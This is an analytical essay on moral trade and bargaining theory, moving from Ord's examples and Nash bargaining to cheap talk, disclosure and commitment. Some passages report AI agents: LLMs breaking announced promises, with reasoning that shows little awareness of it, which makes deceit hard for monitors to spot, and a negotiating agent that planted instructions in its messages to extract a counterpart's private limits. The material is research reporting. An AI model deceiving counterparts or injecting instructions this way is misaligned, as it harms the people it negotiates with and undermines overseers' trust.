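*Moral Trade*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2015), begins with two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering in modern meat production. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, doesn't think animals matter morally, and eats meat because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will give 1% of her income to the poor. Paul accepts a small inconvenience, and several hundred dollars a year go to the cause he cares about. Victoria cares about poverty too, but not enough to give that much for its own sake, so she gives it because the deal roughly doubles what she achieves for animals.

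In Ord's other case, the parties are directly opposed. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity that is fighting a bill in Congress, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity that supports it. An onlooker points out that the two gifts would cancel each other, so they both give to Oxfam, which they both like. On guns alone their dispute is zero-sum, like that of the two clubs at w = 1, so they can make a deal only because they both also value Oxfam's work.

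The donations don't have to cancel exactly for the trade to be worthwhile. Suppose each donor thinks their own side's lobbyists are twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca then thinks the opposing $1,000 offsets only $500 of her own $1,000, so the two donations together are worth $500 to her cause. If both donors give to Oxfam instead, it receives $2,000. She should accept the trade if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her lobbyists.

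Ord defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". This includes someone paying a stranger to give up meat, even though only the payer gains morally. Two charities swapping a car for a website redesign isn't moral trade, even if both think the world is better for it, because their different needs made the swap possible.

To show which trades are possible, Ord scores every option by each party's moral view and plots the two scores as a point on a graph. He removes any option that another one beats on one view without doing worse on the other, which leaves the Pareto optimal options. He then marks the disagreement point, which is what the parties would do without a deal. A voluntary agreement has to lie above and to the right of this point. An option that a neutral observer would rate highly may still fail because one party would do better without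 a deal.

Sometimes no single option passes this test. Ord imagines two people who spend a Sunday afternoon on separate moral projects. They would achieve more by working together on either one, but each slightly prefers working alone to joining the other's project. Suppose working alone is worth 5 to each, and a joint afternoon is worth 10 to the person whose project it is and 4 to the helper. Neither will agree to be the helper, but a coin toss to decide whose project they work on is worth 7 to each on average. They could also take turns each week, or the one who gets help could redirect some donations to a charity the other chooses.

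### Performance, and what would have happened anyway

Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade, and he distinguishes two kinds of trust. The first, factual trust, is about whether the other side does what it promised. A customer can see the greengrocer hand over the apples, but Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats. She can ask him once a year and end the deal if he has broken it, or they can both put money in escrow and lose it if they break the deal. Someone who believes that breaking promises is wrong is also easier to trust, whereas most forms of consequentialism imply that people should break an unenforceable deal when doing so does more good and no reputation is at stake.

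Counterfactual trust is trust that the other side would not have done the same thing without the deal. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria's money does nothing for animals. No receipt can show what Paul would have done otherwise, and he may not know himself. Ord thinks contract law can't solve this problem, and that long agreements make it worse because people can't predict what they would do years from now. He recommends arrangements lasting a year or so between friends or people whose character is known.

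Trading with friends also has a drawback, because a friend might have helped for nothing. This is less of a problem with enemies. Christopher can be fairly sure that Rebecca, a gun-rights campaigner, wasn't already planning to send her lobbying money to Oxfam. But he can't be sure how much she had meant to give to lobbying, since she gains by overstating it. The same incentive could lead people to behave worse in order to be paid for stopping. Ord gives the example of a man who starts eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to give it up. Ord expects this to reduce the value of moral trade without making it harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they thought the offers backfired.

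A website called Repledge tried to create a market for such deals before the 2012 US presidential election. Supporters of the two parties would pledge money, the site would match opposing pledges and send them to charities, and any surplus would go to the party that had raised more. The site never carried out a trade. Ord suspects that unresolved legal questions stopped it, since the Federal Election Commission had split 3–3 on the founder's request for advice. A later account says the commission eventually approved the scheme and that the founder ran out of money.

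### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

Ord leaves open which of the acceptable options the parties will choose. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature as it is, competing with animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering in it even if that means losing most wild habitat. The winner gets everything, which each side values at 100, and the loser gets 0, so with even odds, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists care most about large animals and species diversity, so the welfarists could remove much of the suffering among insects without taking those away. Tomasik supposes that such a compromise is worth 60 to each side.

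Total victory for the ecologists is the point (100, 0), the compromise is (60, 60), and total victory for the welfarists is (0, 100), with the ecologists' figure first. The straight lines between neighbouring points represent lotteries over those two outcomes. The points and lines together form the frontier, the set of deals where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. At even odds, many deals on the frontier are better for both sides than fighting, because they give each side more than 50.

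John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the deal with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. If fighting is worth d₁ to the ecologists and d₂ to the welfarists, they choose the (x, y) that maximises

(x − d₁)(y − d₂).

At even odds this is (60, 60), where the product is 10 × 10 = 100.

If the ecologists would win a fight 70% of the time, the disagreement point is (70, 30), and they will no longer accept (60, 60). The acceptable part of the frontier runs from (70, 45) to (80, 30), along the line y = 150 − 1.5x. The product of the two gains is (x − 70)(120 − 1.5x), which is largest at x = 75, so the Nash solution is (75, 37.5). The ecologists gain 5 and the welfarists gain 7.5. The Nash solution is the point where a small shift in the ecologists' favour would increase their gain by the same percentage as it reduced the welfarists' gain.

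Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975. A side's best possible gain is the most it could gain if the other side got only its disagreement payoff. The rule gives both sides the same fraction of their best possible gains, and makes that fraction as large as is feasible. With disagreement payoffs of 70 for the ecologists and 30 for the welfarists, the best possible gains are 10 and 15. Each side can get half, so the result is again (75, 37.5). The two rules give the same result here because the acceptable part of the frontier is a single straight line, and the solution under both is its midpoint.

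The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions differ if, at even odds, a law rules out every deal worth more than 60 to the welfarists. The Nash solution stays at (60, 60) because that deal is still available and the law has removed only deals that the parties had already passed over. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (61.9, 57.1) because the law reduces the welfarists' best possible gain from 16.7 to 10 while the ecologists' stays at 16.7.

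Nash's rule is the only one that always picks a Pareto-optimal deal, treats the parties alike, doesn't depend on the units in which each measures its payoff, and isn't affected by removing options it would not have chosen. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule lacks the last property, but it never leaves one side worse off when that side's prospects improve at every level of the other's payoff and the other's best possible result stays the same. Under Nash's rule, such a change can leave that side worse off. I don't think either property is obviously more important.

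### Power and the disagreement point

When the odds shift from even to 70–30 in the ecologists' favor, the welfarists drop from 60 to 37.5, although neither side's values have changed. The ecologists can now get 70 by fighting, so they have no reason to accept less. Tomasik accepts this result, writing that compromises are necessarily weighted by power, that "might makes right" in this sense, and that there seems to be no way around it.

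That argument rules out any deal that gives the stronger party less than 70 or the weaker party less than 30, but it doesn't rule out (70, 45), which gives the whole gain from peace to the weaker party. Power limits the range of deals, but the parties still need a principle for choosing within it.

Whether power should set the limits depends partly on where it comes from. Many people would think it fair for the ecologists to get more if their 70% chance came from the support of 70% of voters, but few would if it came from having more guns. The formula treats the two cases alike. A bargain that reflects the balance of force is also a modus vivendi, and the weaker side will want to reopen it as soon as its odds improve. Tomasik advises a small movement that expects to grow against settling early for too little, much as the founders of a promising company might refuse to sell.

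The disagreement point also depends on what the parties will do if talks fail. Suppose a fight would destroy a fifth of whatever the winner gets. At 70–30 the disagreement point falls to (56, 24), and the Nash solution becomes (70, 45). The destruction takes 14 from the ecologists' fallback and only 6 from the welfarists', so the weaker side gets a better deal. Suppose instead that a court prevents either side from fighting, and if talks fail they live apart, which is worth 40 to each. Then the Nash solution is (60, 60), regardless of who has the bigger army. Much of the argument over fair terms is therefore about the fallback, and a party may try to make the other's fallback worse.

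Compromise is also not always better than fighting. If the frontier were a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100), a guaranteed half would be worth the same as an even chance of getting everything. An agent with increasing returns would rather fight than split. Tomasik gives the example of someone who values a happy brain by the square of its size, so half the matter in the universe is worth only a quarter as much to them as all of it. Such agents could still avoid war by tossing a coin for everything, if they could trust the loser to accept the result.

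### Comparing values across agents

The figure of 100 for victory does not mean that ecologists and welfarists want victory equally. It only fixes a scale for each. One side may regard defeat as a catastrophe and the other as a disappointment, and the numbers would look the same. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules avoid the problem, because multiplying one side's figures by ten leaves the chosen deal unchanged. Two other well-known rules do need a common scale. The egalitarian rule makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible, and the utilitarian rule maximises the sum. Applied to the deals that both sides would accept at 70–30, the four rules give:

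| Rule | Ecologists | Welfarists |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 75 | 37.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 75 | 37.5 |
| Egalitarian | 76 | 36 |
| Utilitarian | 70 | 45 |

The egalitarian rule gives the stronger party more than the other rules do, because it equalises gains over the disagreement point and leaves the 70–30 advantage unchanged. The utilitarian result depends entirely on how each side's points are scaled. If a point for the welfarists counts for only half as much as a point for the ecologists, the largest total moves to (80, 30), at the other end of the range.

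An observer might guess at the right scale for comparing two people's pleasures, but with two moral theories it is hard to say what a guess would be about. Ord sees no clear way to weight the gains of different moral views against each other, and notes that many theories are incompatible with putting any number on moral differences. Parties who can't compare their values can still recognise a Pareto improvement, but they can't tell who gained more from it. Rules like Nash's can still pick an agreement for them, but only by leaving out that comparison.

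### When the parties disagree about fairness

Each of these rules is defensible, but parties who insist on different ones can fail to cooperate. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two players want to attend the same concert. Bach is worth 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, Stravinsky is worth 2 to each, and if they go to different concerts both get nothing. A utilitarian picks Bach, which has the highest total, 5. An egalitarian picks Stravinsky, which gives both players the same amount. Tossing a fair coin to choose the concert gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product of the three options. If one player insists on the utilitarian rule and the other on the egalitarian rule, they can end up at different concerts with nothing.

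Impartial principles rule out some outcomes. For example, no impartial rule would select (1, 11) over (15, 10), because (1, 11) has a lower total, more inequality and a lower payoff for the worse-off player. In a symmetric game, where the players could swap places without changing anything, the same fair coin toss satisfies every impartial rule. But impartial rules can lead to different outcomes in asymmetric games, and most real disputes are asymmetric.

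Stastny and colleagues trained simple AI agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated. In asymmetric bargaining games, they did slightly worse if they had learned the same fairness rule and much worse if they had learned different ones. In one game, the agents punished some of the other side's moves as cheating, even though those moves followed an impartial rule. People do this too, and it can turn a disagreement about fairness into a feud.

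The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable rules. An agent that noticed its partner following a different fair rule picked again from its own set, and it punished only real defection. Coordination now failed only when the two sets had no rule in common. But an agent that accepts either of two rules will end up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on, so each side wants the other to be the flexible one. The agents also knew each other's payoffs exactly, whereas real negotiators don't and have reasons to misreport their own.

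### Should principles be for sale?

The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2025) formally models Ord's gun case in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, a draft he presented that January, and asks whether people would accept such deals. A Democrat and a Republican each have $100, which they can give to their own party or to public parks. Each values a dollar at γ if it goes to their own party, −γ if it goes to the other party, and α if it goes to parks. If both give to their parties, the donations cancel and each gets 0. If both give to parks, each gets 200α. If only one gives to parks, the other gets 100γ + 100α. When γ is larger than α, each does better by cheating and giving to their party, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

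Pelc's formulas don't quite support his conclusions that strong partisans should find the deal less attractive and that a more committed opponent should make it more attractive. A deal that both sides keep is worth 200α however strongly either feels. A higher γ increases one's own temptation to cheat. The opponent's γ doesn't enter one's own payoff, though a higher one is a reason to worry about being cheated.

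He then put hypothetical deals to about 4,300 Americans in two surveys. In the first, 86% accepted a deal over party donations and 73% accepted one over donations to pro-choice and pro-life groups. In the second, which ran in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, 83% accepted. Strong partisans were less willing than moderates (78% against 88%), but how committed the opponent was made almost no difference. Pelc suggests that the appeal of disarming a zealot and the dislike of dealing with one cancel out. A simpler explanation is that, in his own formulas, the opponent's zeal has no direct effect on the value of the deal.

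The money was imaginary, and agreeing to help a children's hospital makes a person look good, so I expect fewer people would sign up in practice. The reasons people gave for hesitating are more informative. Pelc emphasises that distrust of the other party was the most common single worry, but two of the listed answers were objections of principle, that people shouldn't make deals over moral beliefs and that the deal would betray one's own. On reproductive rights, 329 of 1,122 respondents chose one of those two objections, and 256 chose distrust. Pelc had expected that telling people beforehand that members of Congress trade votes would make the idea seem normal, but it made them less willing.

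One version of the objection is that a deal gives people the wrong motive. A pro-choice campaigner, for example, wants others to respect reproductive rights because they see that it is right, and not for some other reason. Ord replies that society already gives people non-moral reasons to behave well, for instance by jailing murderers, and few people object that this spoils their motives. He adds, following Aristotle, that acting well for the wrong reason can become a habit and eventually a virtue.

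This doesn't help someone who worries about what she herself gives up. For her, it matters whether the trade would break a strict duty. Christopher has no strict duty to fund gun control rather than Oxfam, so he violates no duty by switching. But if five strangers offered to give up meat in exchange for Victoria starting to eat it, she might well refuse, even though fewer animals would suffer. Ord grants that a trade can't require anyone to do what she believes is forbidden, and none of his examples requires this. The objection therefore succeeds against some trades, but it is weak when people only redirect their optional good deeds.

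The form of compensation also matters. Tomasik points to research on sacred values, which people refuse to weigh against ordinary goods. Offering people money to compromise on such a value tends to harden their refusal, but they may agree if the other side compromises on something it holds sacred in return.

Experiments also suggest that people would often rather harm their own side than help their opponents. *Individuals prefer to harm their own group*, a set of studies on issues such as abortion and gun control, made people choose between damaging their own side and supporting the opposing one. When Fridman and Gershon (2023) repeated the test in *Reply to Kasper et al*, only a third of those deciding between organisations added a dollar to the opponents' funds, and the rest took a dollar from their own side's. In *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural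 groups*, members of groups formed around moral convictions could help their own group and, at no extra expense, its rivals. Of those who contributed, 85% helped only their own. Rebecca and Christopher's deal suits people like this because each withholds money from their own side and gives none to the other. A deal like Victoria and Paul's, in which each works for the other's cause, may be much harder to arrange between enemies than it was between friends.

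## Communication: what talk can and cannot settle

Parties looking for a deal have to tell each other what they want, what they would accept and what they mean to do. Economists call such messages cheap talk when they don't directly change anyone's payoffs, bind no one and can't be checked. Cheap talk can affect the outcome only by changing what the listener expects, so a sensible listener will ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing if it were false.

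### Announcing what one will do

In the stag hunt, a hunter who goes after hares gets 3 whatever his partner does, so he gains nothing by tricking his partner into hunting the stag. A hunter who plans to hunt the stag needs his partner to join him, so he wants his plan known. An announcement of "stag" is therefore believable, and two hunters who both make it can hunt the stag together.

With more hunters, each announcement has to be more reliable. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses a four-player stag hunt in which each player gets 10 if all four hunt the stag, 3 for hunting hare, and nothing for hunting the stag if anyone else doesn't. If each of the others independently hunts the stag with probability p, hunting it yields 10p³ on average. This is better than hunting hare only if p is above about 67%, compared with 30% for a single partner.

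Mild ill will can make the announcement uninformative even if the game remains a stag hunt. Suppose each hunter subtracts a tenth of the other's payoff from his own. Hunting the stag together is now worth 3.6 to each and hunting hares together 2.7, but a hare hunter whose partner waits for the stag in vain gets 3. Both still do best by hunting the stag together. But a hunter who has decided on hares now prefers that his partner wait for the stag, so he would say "stag" just as a stag hunter would, and his partner can't infer his plan from what he says. Robert Aumann made this point about a similar game in 1990.

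Talk also helps the two concert-goers from the last section, who prefer different concerts but would rather go to either together than go alone. If only one of them can speak, she names her favourite and the other does best to follow. If they speak at the same time and name different concerts, they still haven't coordinated.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cheap talk between purely self-interested players achieves nothing. An Emacs club that believes Vi's promise to help still does better by staying at its own booth. Whatever the Emacs club plans to do, it wants Vi's help, so it would promise its own help even if it didn't plan to give it.

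This assumes that breaking a promise doesn't bother the club. Suppose it bothers the members as much as losing k signups would. Emacs will then keep its promise only if k is larger than the 5 + 10w it gains by defecting, where w is again its hostility to Vi. Whether talk can work in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much people mind breaking their word, particularly to someone they oppose.

### Promises between people

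People in experiments cooperate much more after talking. David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) pooled more than a hundred experiments from 1958 to 1992 on prisoner's dilemmas and their group versions, and found that communication raised the cooperation rate by about 40 percentage points. Daniel Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) combined 45 estimates and found an average effect of about one standard deviation, which is large for this kind of research. Face-to-face discussion had a much bigger effect (1.21 standard deviations) than written messages (0.46), so what people promise is probably only part of the explanation. Most participants in these studies are strangers with no quarrel, so we can't assume the same effect between people who think each other's aims are bad.

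Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006) studied promises in *Promises and Partnership*. In their game, player A can either take $5 for each player or trust player B. If A trusts B, B can keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. If B rolls, B gets $10 and A has a five-in-six chance of getting $12 and otherwise gets nothing. An A who ends up with nothing can't tell whether B kept the money or rolled and was unlucky. Without messages, 56% of As trusted B and 44% of Bs chose to roll. When B could first write A a note, 74% of As trusted B and 67% of Bs chose to roll. Each condition had only 40 to 50 pairs. B's reputation was not at stake, so something other than fear of being found out led many Bs to roll.

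Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation was that B would feel guilty about letting A down, because B believes A expects the roll. Christoph Vanberg (2008) tested this by secretly giving some players a new partner, to whom somebody else had made a promise. These players knew about the promise but honoured it less often than players honoured their own. That suggests people care about keeping their word, and not only about avoiding disappointing others. This is mildly encouraging for cooperation between rivals, since someone who doesn't mind disappointing an enemy may still dislike breaking a promise. The wording of a promise also matters. In a follow-up, Charness and Dufwenberg let B send only a ready-made promise, which increased cooperation much less than a note in B's own words.

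### Promises between AI agents

LLM agents, AI systems that use large language models to take actions, don't obviously share this dislike of breaking a promise. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six kinds of one-shot game. They told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its actual move. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29% for a small Qwen model to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

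That average mixes different cases. Sometimes a player can gain by changing its announced move without hurting the group, for example by staying away from a bar that is about to be overcrowded. The models made such changes 73% of the time. When a change would benefit the player but hurt the group, which is the case that matters for cooperation, they made it 38% of the time. Even this figure may overstate how often the models would break their own promises, because the researchers assigned the announcements and the prompt told each model to maximise its payout. People also keep ready-made promises less often than their own. Another model graded the reasoning behind 20,428 of the broken announcements. For most models, the majority of this reasoning showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise, though written reasoning may leave out part of what produced the choice. An overseer who searches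 an agent's reasoning for talk of deceit would therefore miss many broken promises.

Talk looks more useful when agents meet repeatedly. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 pairs of small open models through ten rounds of one of four games, including the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. In half of the pairs, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every round. Mutual cooperation was 26 to 30 percentage points higher with messages, depending on the game. Agents switched moves between rounds 64% of the time without messages and 19% with them. But two of the four models switched more than 90% of the time without messages, even in a game where cooperating is best for a player whatever the other does. Some of the benefit therefore came from reducing this odd switching in small models, which is little evidence about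 trust.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents could go to war, and public messages reduced war overall. One model, Sonnet, repeatedly cited the group's record, once celebrating "ten periods of perfect cooperation". Such a statement is more than cheap talk because the other agents can check it against what happened.

### How conflict limits honest reports

Agents also talk about facts that only one of them knows. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this in 1982. Suppose Vi knows how much work the fair needs, a number t that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Emacs chooses the amount of work it does, a. Emacs wants a to equal t, while Vi wants a to be slightly higher, at t + b. Each agent's loss is the square of the difference between a and the amount it wants.

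If Emacs took exact reports at face value, Vi would add b to every one of them. If Emacs subtracted b, Vi would add 2b, and so on. No exact report can survive this, but a vague one can. Suppose Vi says only whether t is below or above some cutoff x. Emacs then picks the middle of the range, which is x/2 after "below" and (1 + x)/2 after "above". For Vi to be honest on both sides of the cutoff, it must be indifferent between the two messages when t is exactly x. Its ideal, x + b, must then lie halfway between Emacs's two responses:

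x + b = ½[x/2 + (1 + x)/2], so x = ½ − 2b.

The cutoff is above 0 only if the conflict, b, is below ¼. Otherwise, Emacs learns nothing from what Vi says. At b = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3, and Emacs puts in 0.15 or 0.65. With messages this vague, Vi tells the truth because a lie would move Emacs too far. For example, if t is 0.25, Vi would like Emacs to put in 0.35. Vi gets 0.15 by telling the truth and would get 0.65 by lying, which is further from 0.35.

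Smaller conflicts allow more precise reports. An equilibrium with N messages requires 2N(N − 1)b < 1, so b = 0.1 allows at most two messages, while b = 0.05 allows three, with cutoffs at 2/15 and 7/15. At b = 0.1, even a two-message report reduces Emacs's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031, and Vi's falls by the same amount. So Vi is also worse off, on average, because Emacs can't fully believe Vi. The model also always has an equilibrium in which Vi talks at random and Emacs ignores what Vi says, and enemies who expect lies may get stuck there.

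### Signals and proof

A speaker can be more convincing by doing something that a liar would not find worthwhile. Suppose the clubs are due to meet at ten fairs, and Emacs wonders whether Vi is honest or plans to cheat at the first opportunity. At w = 0, Emacs's trust is worth 5 points a fair to an honest Vi, or 50 in all. A cheat would gain 10 at the first fair and nothing after Emacs found out. If Vi first gives up something worth 20 points, say by donating to charity, Emacs can infer that Vi is honest.

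At w = 0.5, trust is worth 25 to an honest club and 12.5 to a cheat, so the sacrifice has to fall within that narrower range. At w = 0.9, it is worth 5 to an honest club and 14.5 to a cheat, so any sacrifice worth making for an honest club would be even more worthwhile for a cheat. Such signals also fail at any w if the clubs will meet only once, since a cheat then always gains more from being trusted. Mikhail Gorbachev sent a signal of this kind in 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops without waiting for the West to do the same. A government planning an attack would have found it hard to give up that many troops.

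Proof is better still when it is available. Suppose a country's army has a strength from 1 to 10, and the country can let inspectors in. If it refuses, a rival might assume average strength, 5.5. Every country with a strength of 6 or more then gains by allowing inspection. Refusal now suggests a strength between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so countries at 4 and 5 allow inspection too. The reasoning continues until only a country with the weakest army has nothing to gain from inspection, so refusing reveals its weakness. Economists call this unraveling.

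Unraveling can stop early if inspection is expensive or if the rival isn't sure the country can prove anything. Proof can also hurt the party that gives it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) deals with cases where a fully informed listener would offer the speaker terms barely better than walking away. In some equilibria, the speaker ends up worse off than if she could prove nothing, because the listener expects proof and draws conclusions from silence.

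### Deals that private values block

Haggling raises the same problem when only each side knows how much it wants the deal. In Ord's example, Paul becomes a vegetarian in return for Victoria giving money to the poor. Suppose Paul has a minimum donation he would accept, and Victoria has a maximum she would give. Each figure is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1,000 a year, and each person knows only their own. They each write down an amount, and if Victoria's is at least as high as Paul's, they settle on the midpoint.

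Both Paul and Victoria have a reason to be dishonest here, since Paul can raise the donation by asking for more than his minimum and Victoria can lower it by offering less than her maximum. In 1983, Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out an equilibrium of this game in which Paul asks for two thirds of his minimum plus $250, and Victoria offers two thirds of her maximum plus about $83. If his minimum is $400 and her maximum is $600, he asks for $517, she offers $483, and they miss a deal that would have been worth $200 to them together. They agree only if her maximum exceeds his minimum by at least $250. They therefore miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the smaller ones and account for only 16% of the possible gains.

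Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the same year that when the two ranges overlap, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without outside money. The difficulty is getting both sides to be honest. Victoria has no reason to understate her maximum if she pays Paul's minimum, $400, because her report then can't affect the price. Paul likewise has no reason to exaggerate his minimum if his cause receives Victoria's maximum, $600. Someone else must then supply the missing $200, which is the entire gain from the deal. The result doesn't apply if both know that her maximum is above his minimum, since any price in between will then do, and the loss from missed deals shrinks in a market with many buyers and sellers. Enemies dealing one to one, each unsure how much the other hates the idea, have neither advantage.

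### Disclosing only to those who won't exploit it

The theorem assumes that people can lie about their values. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) examines what agents could achieve if they could reveal their values verifiably, and could make doing so conditional on how the other side would use the information.

Their leading example is a war over territory. Suppose, for illustration, that the territory is worth 1 and fighting takes 0.1 from each country. South has a 30% chance of winning a war if it is weak and a 70% chance if it is strong, and North thinks the two equally likely. War is therefore worth 0.2 to a weak South and 0.6 to a strong one. North can offer 0.6 and keep 0.4 for certain, or offer 0.2, which only a weak South accepts. The low offer gives North 0.8 half the time and a war worth 0.2 the other half, an average of 0.5.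 So North makes the low offer, and a strong South fights.

South could invite inspectors to see its army, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. North would launch a surprise attack if it knew which of two places was weak, but not if it had to guess. If a strong South proved its strength, North would offer it 0.6, no more than South expects from war, and would then attack the weak point as well. A strong South therefore keeps the inspectors out, even though proof of its strength would have prevented the war.

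Now suppose each country hands its decisions to a program that can examine the other's program. Under the deal they are aiming for, a weak South gets 0.25, a strong South gets 0.7, and North never attacks the weak point. South's program works out what North's program would do with full information. If it would make the target offer and leave the weak point alone, South's program discloses everything and both carry out the deal. Otherwise, South's program discloses nothing and South falls back on a response that punishes North. Both types of South do better than before, and North's average rises from 0.5 to 0.525. North gains nothing by submitting a program that would attack, because South's program would never tell it where the weak point is.

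Each program could wait forever to see whether the other will disclose. Di Giovanni and Clifton avoid this by making each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulate the other. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of it when ε is 1%. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that in their idealised setting, every efficient outcome that leaves each party at least as well off as being punished can be an equilibrium. These outcomes include deals that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out for parties who can lie.

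Neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems have these abilities. A party must show that the program it has displayed is the one in control, and displaying the program might reveal the secrets it was meant to protect. One proposal is to put copies of two AI agents in a sealed box, where they read each other's code and report only their decisions. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to take out anything else. Even then, agents from different developers might be unable to interpret each other's commitments, and they would still need to agree on a target.

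### What negotiating agents give away

Current AI agents may reveal too much, and to the wrong party. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited people to write instructions for negotiating agents, then had every agent negotiate with every other over a chair, a lease and a job. The published study included more than 180,000 negotiations, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. An earlier version, with about 120,000, gives many of the details.

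Agents with warmer instructions reached agreement more often, which raised their overall results in the lease and job negotiations, where the parties could trade concessions on several issues. When agents did reach a deal, the warmer ones got less out of it and the more dominant ones got more, so much of the benefit of warmth came from avoiding deadlock. The researchers scored instructions people had written rather than assigning warmth at random, so warm instructions may also have been better in other ways. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will keep negotiating however badly the other treats it.

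The agent that claimed the most value for itself planted instructions in its messages that got the other agent to reveal its private bargaining position. It then pressed for better terms whenever an offer fell short of what it had learned the other agent would accept. South feared the same from the inspectors, and here the victim had no program checking who was asking. Its counterparts rated the agent among the worst 4% to deal with, which lowered its overall ranking. The overall winner reasoned at length before negotiating and had safeguards to keep that reasoning private. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked near the top on creating value, claiming value and leaving a good impression. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so newer ones may be harder to trick. But an agent that can't keep secrets is a poor representative in any negotiation where the other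 side would exploit them.

### Is bluffing wrong?

If Paul would accept $400, he hides his limit by asking for $517, but he lies about it if he says "I wouldn't do it for less than $517". Most people see a difference between the two, though someone who judges acts only by their immediate results will see little, because the number and the risk of losing a good deal are the same. Victoria can accept or reject a proposed price on its merits, but when Paul makes a claim about his limit, he is asking her to rely on his word.

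Staying silent is more honest than lying. But if Paul answers questions about his limit whenever the answer helps him, others will infer from his silence at other times that the answer would hurt him, as happened with the weak army. To keep his limit secret without lying, he has to refuse such questions as a rule, even when the truth would help him.

Albert Carr argued in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968) that business resembles poker, where nobody thinks worse of a player for bluffing because everyone knows the rules. The American Bar Association takes a similar view of claims about an acceptable settlement. Its model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but according to the official commentary, people don't ordinarily take such claims as statements of material fact. The philosopher Thomas Carson holds that a false statement is a lie only if the speaker vouches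 for its truth, which negotiators may not be doing when they state their limits. He thinks misstating one's position is usually permissible when one has good reason to believe the other side is doing the same.

Shared expectations partly excuse exaggeration. If Victoria knows that people in Paul's position always add $100, she subtracts it and nobody is deceived, but Paul gains nothing either. A bluff works only by misleading someone who didn't discount it enough, so the excuse is weakest when the bluff succeeds. Carr can reply that poker players accept being fooled now and then as part of the game. They do, but they can choose not to play, and a tenant who needs somewhere to live doesn't have that choice.

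People with conflicting values are also the least likely to share a convention about bluffing. Early Quaker shopkeepers sold at fixed prices because they thought it was lying to ask for more than they would accept. A customer used to haggling would have taken their first price as an opening bid, and the shopkeeper would have thought the customer was a liar. When it isn't clear that both sides follow the same custom, custom doesn't excuse a bluff, and a negotiator who wants to keep a limit private should decline to state it. The same applies to a developer deciding what an AI agent may say on someone's behalf.

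The custom of bluffing in negotiations does not excuse lies about facts that determine whether the deal is worth anything. Paul tells such a lie if he has already decided to give up meat but tells Victoria that he never would without her donation. Lies about the most or least a party would accept are less serious, but they can backfire. If Paul says that his minimum is $517 and Victoria offers $483, which he would have been glad to accept, he must either turn it down or take it and show her that she can't trust what he says.

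## Commitment: making a promise credible

A person who says what she will do is still free to do something else. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up some of this freedom can be an advantage, because other people act on what they expect her to do. In one of his examples, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to release his victim, but fears that the victim will identify him to the police. The victim would promise anything to get out, so the kidnapper has no reason to believe his promise of silence. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to a shameful secret, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who can then expose him if he talks. Because the victim can no longer talk safely, the kidnapper can believe his promise and release him, even if the victim thinks no better of him than before.

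Schelling also noted that the legal privileges of a corporation include the right to be sued. This right helps a firm borrow money, because few people would lend to one that nobody could take to court.

### Visible, hard to undo and in time

Hume's two farmers could solve their problem with a pledge. The farmer whose corn is ripe today leaves his horse with the parson, who will return it only if the farmer helps his neighbour tomorrow. If the horse is worth more to the farmer than a day's work, he will turn up, and a neighbour who knows this can safely help today. The pledge fails if the neighbour never hears about it, if the farmer can talk the parson into giving the horse back, or if he hands the horse over in the evening, too late for his neighbour to help that day.

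A player can make a promise credible by having an agent carry it out. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give the example of a player who hands the decision to someone else with instructions that the player can't later change. An AI system with fixed instructions could be such an agent, provided that the other side can see the instructions and that the person it acts for (the principal) can't change them.

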